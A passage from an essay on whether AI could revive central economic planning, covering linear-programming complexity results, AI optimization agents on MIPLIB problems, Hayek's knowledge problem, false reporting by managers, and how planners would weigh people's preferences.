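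Theorists have also lowered the guaranteed limit on computing time. In 2019 Michael Cohen, Yin Tat Lee and Zhao Song showed how to solve a linear program in roughly the time it takes to multiply two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers, which was then about *n*^2.37. In theory, this brings the computation needed for central planning close to that needed by Axtell's traders. In October 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model lowered the exponent for multiplication to 2.25. *Open No More*, by the computer scientist Fortnow (2026), highlights this result among the 722 manuscripts the company had posted the night before. The limit for linear programming doesn't automatically fall as far, because it also depends on how fast one can multiply long, thin tables. Techkoll's *OpenAI hävdar i ny preprint att matrismultiplikationens exponent är exakt 9/4* (2026) reports a second OpenAI paper, from November, that puts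 the exponent at exactly 9/4, which means multiplication can't get much faster.

Working solvers don't use multiplication methods of this kind, which are faster only at impractically large sizes. The methods still undercut Shalizi's claim, because he was arguing from theoretical guarantees.

On November 24, 2026, OpenAI posted a result that sounds even more relevant to Gosplan, a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming found by one of its models. This answers the ninth problem on Stephen Smale's list of open problems in mathematics, as Faisal (2026) notes in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*.

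The mathematician Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, explains how a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming differs from what mathematicians had before. They had known that linear programming takes polynomial time since Leonid Khachiyan published the ellipsoid method in 1979, but the bound depended on *L*, the number of bits needed to write down the data. If the numbers had more digits, the method might need more steps, as well as more work per step. With a strongly polynomial algorithm, the number of steps depends only on the number of variables and constraints.

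A strongly polynomial algorithm, whose number of steps doesn't depend on how many digits the inputs have, would help planners little. Their figures, such as 0.2 tons of steel per ton of oil, are known to only a few digits. The harder problem is the number of variables, and the steps are guaranteed only to grow no faster than some fixed power of that number. The power could be 2 or 30. If it were 4, the algorithm would be slower on large problems than the methods of 2012.

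OpenAI's other optimization result that day matters just as little to planners. It disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, the idea that the number of steps needed to get between any two corners of the range of workable plans grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. A simplex method that visits only exact corners therefore can't run in polynomial time on every problem. But Huiberts reports that the smallest counterexample in the paper has 10^(10^19) dimensions, and she points out that real simplex software doesn't stick to exact corners.

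### Fixed costs

Everything so far assumes that production is linear, in which case any mixture of two workable plans is also workable. Shalizi's counterexample is a regular flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk, which needs a crew, fuel and a runway whether the plane is full or nearly empty. A planner can't average a plan that has the flight with one that doesn't, because half a flight can't be run. Steel mills, assembly lines and software have the same kind of fixed cost. These fixed costs make the planning problem non-convex, and no known general method solves such problems quickly.

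The difficulty comes from the number of combinations. Nove counted nearly 50,000 industrial establishments in the Soviet Union. Deciding only whether to keep each one open would mean choosing among 2^50,000 combinations, a number with about 15,000 digits. Prices also become less useful. If a seat is priced at the cost of carrying one more passenger, the flight never earns back its fixed cost, even when the country is better off with the flight. Shalizi notes that fixed costs cause problems for markets too, leading to monopolies and outcomes that depend on who started first.

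In October 2026 an OpenAI model overturned one of the main assumptions about how hard such problems are. The assumption concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding out whether *n* yes-or-no variables can be set to meet every condition on a list, where each condition involves three variables. Any 3-SAT problem can be written as a planner's choice of which plants to open, so a fast method for all such plans would also be a fast method for 3-SAT. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case, for some fixed *c* above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives a running time for the new algorithm that replaces *cn* with a constant multiple of *n* × log log *n* / √(log *n*). For large enough *n* this is smaller than any fixed fraction of *n*, so the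 hypothesis is false.

Theorists had used the hypothesis to show that many other problems take exponential time. Those arguments no longer hold, so they do not prove that computing a plan with fixed costs must take fully exponential time.

This does not make an actual plan any easier to compute. With 50,000 yes-or-no choices, a constant of 1 and logarithms to base 2, the new exponent is still about 50,000. The optimization researcher Recht (2026), in *Galactus the Devourer*, asked ChatGPT about the algorithm and learned that it tries every possibility unless there are more than 10^(10^25) variables, a number far larger than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the universe.

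The larger question, whether problems like 3-SAT can be solved in polynomial time, is still open. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he had been 97 percent confident that they can't. He lowered that to 95 percent when the hypothesis was disproved, then raised it to 96 after a related result in November.

### AI agents as optimizers

These bounds all describe the worst case, and the one economy a planner has to plan may be easier. Shalizi admitted that its fixed costs might turn out to cause little difficulty, but saw no reason to expect this. More hopefully, an AI system might be able to study the particular problem and write a method to suit it.

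Rybin (2026), in *GPT 6.2 Astra is superhuman in mathematical optimization*, tested this on problems that existing software had failed to solve. Ten came from MIPLIB, a public library of problems in which some variables must be whole numbers, and others came from libraries of other kinds of problems. They ranged from hundreds of variables to millions. A single agent running OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra worked on each problem for half an hour on average, with instructions to design its own algorithm and prove how good its answer was. The agents combined custom search methods, original proofs and open-source linear programming software. Rybin adds that Anthropic had reported similar results on MIPLIB two weeks earlier, with 300 agents running Claude Fable 5.2.

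Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra solves mathematical optimization challenges* (2026) gives figures for five of the MIPLIB problems. Astra proved that a solution was the best possible for three of them, taking 11, 20 and 34 minutes. One of these three is a vehicle-routing problem with 393,800 variables. Astra found a better solution to the fourth problem and a tighter limit on how good any solution could be. It made no progress on the fifth in 150 minutes.

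Rybin concludes that one agent outperforms all human-designed software. His tests support a narrower claim, because he picked problems on which that software had already failed, and the agents could use such software as a tool. The result is still impressive and directly relevant to planning, because a planner of a real economy would need to find and exploit the peculiarities of a single large problem.

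A solution can be useful before anyone proves it is the best, so it matters less than it might seem that some of these problems had stood open for years. For the packing problem that took 20 minutes, commercial software had already found the best solution in 2019, after 11 hours on 48 processing threads, but nobody had proved that nothing better exists. A factory could have used that solution for seven years without losing anything, and a planning office could likewise use a plan it knew to be within a percent or two of the best. For problems with fixed costs, the exact optimum for a whole country remains out of reach, but the case for needing it is weak.

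In another test, Rybin gave Astra a small neural network for recognizing pictures and asked it to minimize a formula that added a measure of the network's errors on its training pictures to a penalty for large internal numbers. Astra kept lowering the score until the network classified every training picture correctly. But the network was right on only about 70 percent of new pictures, compared with 85 percent for a network trained in the ordinary way.

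## Whether planners could know what to plan for, with or without AI

A planning computer could fail as Astra's picture-recognition network did, by scoring well on the wrong formula. The computer can only maximize the formula it is given, using the figures it has. The planners would still need true reports from the factories, a defensible value for every good, and a way to notice errors in either.

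### False reports

Honest mistakes in the planners' figures are easier to handle than lies. If the figures are too high as often as they are too low, stochastic optimization can still find a plan that does well on average. Lies mostly push the figures in one direction, and Shalizi wrote in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* that there is "no good mathematical way of dealing with this".

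Suppose that machine A, in the workshop that illustrated Kantorovich's method, can make 20 Qs an hour but its manager reports 16. The computer finds the best plan for the reported figure, which moves some of machine B's time to making Qs, and the workshop makes 23 sets instead of 25. A's manager meets the target with 12 minutes to spare.

AI could help with part of this. Meters and cameras would make it hard to lie about how many Qs A had made. But they wouldn't show its capacity, which is how many it could have made. If a manager always ran A at 16, the records would accurately show 16 even if it could make more. An AI could compare A with identical machines elsewhere, which would expose one manager who held back, but not if managers across the whole industry did the same.

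Scott Alexander blamed bad allocation in his Slate Star Codex review, and he thinks incentives were not the main problem. He points out that Soviet managers had strong reasons to meet their targets. Those who failed risked execution under Stalin, and later demotion or a posting to the provinces, while those who did well could get bonuses and promotion. In one story he retells, a Siberian pig farmer needs wood for sties, which the planners forgot because they had milder regions in mind. A nearby factory is about to burn wood it can't use. The farmer buys it illegally and is sentenced to years of hard labor.

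An AI with a list of every stockpile might have matched the farmer with the wood. But the factory was going to burn the wood because returning it was too much trouble, and the managers in the story of the wrecked machine kept quiet about an impossible target because correcting their superiors was dangerous. Allocation failed in both cases partly because nobody gained by reporting the facts to their superiors. In an interview that the free-market site FEE describes with approval, the sociologist Vivek Chibber stresses the incentives that shape the information, which fits the stories better.

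### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Hayek's harder point was that even honest people know things they can't easily report. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) modeled when AI would overturn that argument.

One of their examples is a café chain with a headquarters and two local managers. The three first agree on who will own the cafés. Each then puts in effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighborhood likes to eat. Finally, they divide the earnings, and each party's share depends partly on what it could earn without the others. Owning a café therefore gives a manager more reason to make an effort.

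If a manager can't pass on her local knowledge, headquarters can't run the café without her. Owning the café then gives headquarters no extra reason to invest, and the manager works less hard because she has lost her fallback. The managers should therefore own the cafés, which is Hayek's conclusion.

If AI can write the knowledge down, headquarters can own it along with the ovens, and the benefits of running the cafés together start to count. Let *λ* be the number of times more productive extra effort becomes when headquarters directs both cafés. Let *α* be the share of the value of that effort, between 0 and 1, that a manager could get without headquarters. Central ownership is then certain to be better if

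*λ* > 1 + 3*α*.

If a manager could get half the value alone, coordination has to make effort more than 2.5 times as productive.

AI also lets headquarters keep track of more cafés at once. With *N* cafés, of which headquarters can follow only *K*, the condition becomes

*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

For a hundred cafés and the same *α* of one half, a headquarters that can follow ten of them needs a *λ* of just over 15. If it can follow all hundred, about 1.5 is enough. (Central ownership may also win below these thresholds, since the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.)

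Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early signs of this in retailing. In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell each shop when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store stocked. The four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from under 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent.

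They also list opposing forces. AI may do badly in rare situations with little data, or with very individual tastes. Signals take time to travel, laws on competition and privacy limit central control, and people may want a human judge or therapist. They expect most of these exceptions to shrink, but warn that concentrated economic power tends to bring political power.

The model convincingly explains when a firm should centralize, but it explains much less about a country. The café chain can measure its success in money because it sells to customers who can go elsewhere and buys its ovens at market prices. The model also assumes that whatever AI writes down is true. It weakens Hayek's argument about unspoken knowledge but does not address the problem of the manager who reports 16.

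### Sandbu's argument and the replies

People had hoped for years that data would revive planning. Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, predicted in 2016 that data would make the planned economy bigger, according to Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning*. Robson and Tosi's *AI and Political Economy* quotes the legal scholar Feng Xiang, who called AI the first real alternative to market signals.

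In August 2026 the *Financial Times* columnist Martin Sandbu made the case to a wider audience. He opened his article, reproduced in INDEP's *Financial Times Article Argues That AI Revolutionises The Socialist Calculation Debate* (2026), by suggesting that AI might make the planned economy dreamed of in the twentieth century realistic for the first time. A super-AI with access to the data our devices record about every transaction, he wrote, "would surely bury Hayek". He added that it might even do without prices, by predicting who wants what and who can make it at what cost.

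*The Economist* reported similar hopes in China that month, according to *ИИ-коммунизм*, a Russian summary from Vesti.ru. Some Chinese economists, including people connected with state planning, think AI could solve the problem of shortages, which Gosplan never overcame because it couldn't analyze what people bought. The summary also quotes the economist Daron Acemoglu, who grants that AI could match supply to demand as conditions change. The summary warns that giving the state so much power would be dangerous.

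The economist Saifedean Ammous replied that Sandbu had argued against the wrong opponent. In the post reproduced in Property and Freedom Society's *Ammous Debunking the AI Can Solve the Socialist Calculation Problem Nonsense* (2026), he returned to Mises's argument that without property there are no real profits and losses, because no owner bears them. Shadow prices answer part of this, since a computer can calculate them whoever owns the resource, but they don't give anybody a reason to use it carefully.

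*No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem*, a longer rebuttal from Streetwise Professor, argues that even AI would have only a small fraction of the relevant information. Purchase records may predict which car someone will buy, but they don't reliably show how much that person would work for more goods, which can change from day to day. Production changes too, as machines break and workers find better ways to use them. Firms already struggle to learn what their own employees know, which is one reason they have accounting systems and bonuses.

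The post's best argument is that Sandbu's AI would depend on data from market transactions, which would stop once the AI made the decisions. This holds for machines and ore, which nobody would be trading. The argument is weaker for shoes and bread, because Lange's planners would have left the shops open, and an AI could learn from what people bought there.

American electricity grids work a little like Lange's scheme, as the same post points out. Power producers submit offers and buyers submit bids for each location, sometimes for intervals as short as five minutes, and a central program works out which plants should run. So central optimization can work well on a hard problem with fixed costs. But the program gets its figures from companies that make or lose money depending on the figures they submit, and Gosplan never managed to arrange that.

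The Cosmos Institute makes a more philosophical case, using the example of a bank manager who senses that something is wrong with a borrower asking for more time. She couldn't list the cues, and any record of the meeting is selective, because somebody decided to keep the transcript and leave out the handshake. A model trained on such records learns only from what people chose to keep. The institute concedes that people once said similar things about driving, and that cars now drive themselves, but it argues that reading people is a different kind of skill. That may be true, but it may not matter to a planner. The AI only has to predict which borrowers will repay, which a bank can test, and it can do that without experiencing the meeting as the manager does.

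The essay makes a stronger case about knowledge that doesn't exist yet. Akio Morita launched the Walkman in 1979 although Sony's surveys had found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. No data set contained the demand, because people came to want a Walkman partly by seeing one. APG's *AI and the upside-down world* (2026), a pension investor's reply to Sandbu, makes the same point about the iPhone. It adds that an AI could run experiments too, but somebody would have to decide which ideas to try and which failed ones were worth trying again.

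This is an argument for having many independent decision-makers, and a planned economy could in principle have some. A state could give a thousand inventors their own budgets, but it would then need a rule for when to stop funding them. In a market, losses determine that. Martinelli (2024), in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, doubts that planners or AI could recreate the entrepreneurs they had removed. At least one AI company, Thinking Machines, agrees with Hayek. DBx (2026) quotes it as writing that central planning fails because of the nature of the knowledge it needs, not through "insufficient intelligence".

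### A simulated contest

*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compares a planner with two markets in a computer simulation. Each artificial economy had 150 sectors, ten regions and 140 firms. The planner saw demand with some error, worked out how much every sector had to produce, and gave priority to essentials. In the ordinary market, firms changed their output and prices over ten rounds. The other market, which the paper calls a meta-market, had stronger arbitrage and hedging. Each system's score added up eleven kinds of loss, including unmet demand, inequality, pollution and corruption.

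The planner had the lowest mean loss over ten economies, at 0.10, against 0.27 for the better market and 0.31 for the ordinary one. The ranking held in five further economies and under every set of weights that Fernández Salguero tried.

But Fernández Salguero also lists design choices that help the planner. The planner uses the table of which goods go into making which others, while the firms don't. In a typical run, 40.7 percent of sectors have no firm at all, so the market can't supply their goods. Scattering 140 firms over 150 sectors at random would leave 39 percent empty on average, which is close to that figure. The simulation also sets the planner's violations of people's rights to zero. The five further economies mostly resemble the first ten.

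The simulation also doesn't test the objections that matter most. Lying brings no advantage in it, but only because the chosen penalties deter the one kind of exaggeration it includes. Innovation enters as a penalty in the score, and nobody can invent a new product such as the Walkman. The paper is useful as a design for a fairer comparison, and Fernández Salguero doesn't offer it as evidence that planning works better.

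### Choosing what counts

Somebody had to choose the eleven kinds of loss, just as planners in the workshop have to choose how many Ps they want for each Q. If they want equal numbers, the best plan makes 25 of each. If they want two Ps for every Q, it makes 32 Ps and 16 Qs. Each plan is optimal for its ratio, and no fact about the machines can settle which is better. Kantorovich's given assortment fixes the ratio in advance, but someone still has to choose it.

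Alec Nove used the term "planners' preferences" for the values contained in any such choice. A firm can avoid most of the difficulty by maximizing profit, but Shalizi argues that a country can't, because its planners set the prices that determine the profit. Money is also a claim on goods that other people make, and it makes no sense for an economy to maximize its claims on itself.

The number of choices is also a problem. The plan with 12 billion variables needs a value for each good in each place. Setting one value a second, without sleeping, would take one person 380 years. Shalizi says that in practice any one person, including a dictator, would make most of them up.

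Voting is of limited help because citizens can't compare two lists of 12 billion numbers. They would vote on summaries, such as 5 percent more clothing and less steel, and officials would then have to decide whether this meant children's coats in Smolensk or suits in Moscow. Shalizi objects that these details depend on values just as much as the summary does. Voters would have left most of the decision to the planning office while believing they had made it themselves.

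He makes a similar criticism of markets, which respond only to demand backed by money, so a rich person's whim can outweigh a poor person's hunger. Weighing people's wants by their money is as much a choice of values as any planner's formula. He thinks great inequality causes the problem, and that markets would give much better results if people had roughly equal amounts to spend. He doesn't expect that to be politically easy to achieve.

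AI changes the first of these problems a good deal. A model that had learned each person's tastes could fill in billions of values without choosing them at random. According to the Cosmos Institute, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz has argued that AI, unlike a human planner, can embody the preferences of many or even all people. If such a model filled in the details after a vote, it might follow what people wanted more closely than officials who didn't know them would.

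An AI planner still has to combine the preferences of different people. Suppose a rich man would pay 100 rubles for his third coat, and a poor man could pay only 20 for his first. A model trained on purchases will rank the rich man's coat higher, as a market does. It will count the two men's needs equally only if somebody instructs it to, and that person must also decide what "equally" means when one of the men lives in a colder town. Even an AI with unlimited computing power, like the one imagined in the thought experiment *Max*, would need that instruction.

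So inferring preferences solves the tedious part of the problem but can easily hide the choice of how to weigh people against each other. People could still make that choice openly, because the rule could be short enough to publish and vote on. Checking that the model followed the rule would be much harder. People would also have a reason to mislead the model. Under a plan based on predicted need, someone who pretended to want a coat might get one free, whereas in a shop they would have to pay for it.

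Oliver Klingefjord and Joe Edelman of the Meaning Alignment Institute propose a more modest scheme, in which suppliers would still compete but AI agents would bargain for groups of consumers and pay suppliers for the benefit they deliver. The Cosmos Institute objects that people would then have to choose between rival theories of their own good, built into systems they couldn't inspect. That worry is fair, but a shopper who could switch agents or buy without one would have a way out that a citizen under a single national plan lacks.

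### Finding out that the plan was wrong

Even a plan that everyone agreed on and officials carried out perfectly would disappoint people, because they guess at what they want and what getting it will be like, and some of their guesses are wrong. Shalizi therefore thinks a plan needs constant correction from the people who live with it. In a market, this correction comes from what sells and what doesn't. Both prices and stock levels can carry that information from shops to factories to mines without anyone having to track it. He quotes Trotsky on the need to check the plan through the market.

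Shalizi allowed that some other feedback mechanism might be as rich, adaptive and easy to use as the market, but wrote that nobody had proposed one. AI is now the most plausible candidate. For example, a sale shows that somebody bought a pair of shoes, but an AI system that processed millions of complaints could also detect that the shoes leak, and it could collect comments from people who couldn't afford them.

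Planners also have to correct the mistakes they notice. According to Vesti.ru, late Soviet shops displayed pyramids of canned seaweed because the plan for 1981–85 had scheduled mass production of something hardly anyone wanted. The surplus was obvious without AI. A private cannery would have run out of money, but a Soviet one stopped only when somebody above it gave the order. An AI could recommend that order much sooner, but to replace the market's feedback it would need the power to enforce the order against the ministry in charge. Somebody would then need the power to overrule the AI.

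### Whether a perfect plan would be freedom

Spufford also questioned whether people should want such a plan even if it worked. Kantorovich's prices were attractive because they could let a society steer its economy toward a goal it had chosen, instead of leaving the outcome to millions of separate decisions. But its members would still spend their days obeying the results of a calculation. Spufford suspected that optimal allocation "solves the wrong problem", and asked why people who dislike being ruled by the market should prefer to be ruled by planners, even if the planners were carrying out the people's collective choice.

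The objection is strongest against a scheme like Glushkov's, which relies on orders. Under calculated prices, people could still choose their jobs and what they buy. But they could not escape a bad goal, because every price in the country would push them toward it.

In a comment on Spufford's post, Donald Johnson guessed that a vastly superior intelligence could make a utopia for humans much as humans could make one for hamsters, by keeping out the cat and providing little wheels. Hamsters may be comfortable in a place like that, but they have no say in running it.

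Alexander, who also writes about the risks of AI, discussed the fear in the book that an economy could stop serving people. Spufford describes Marx's picture of capitalism as a dance in which goods seem alive and people half dead. Alexander compared this to the late Soviet factories, which turned good materials into things nobody wanted. He wrote that the planners had meant the economy to exist for the people but ended up punishing people over targets for useless products. He attributed this to Moloch, his name for the pressures that lead societies to outcomes almost nobody in them would choose.

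Shalizi thinks no design can remove this danger entirely. A bureaucracy, or even a thoroughly democratic state, can feel as alien to the people inside it as a market does. He would use these institutions to check one another, relying more on markets in some places and on public provision or democratic control in others. He expects many of these experiments to fail.
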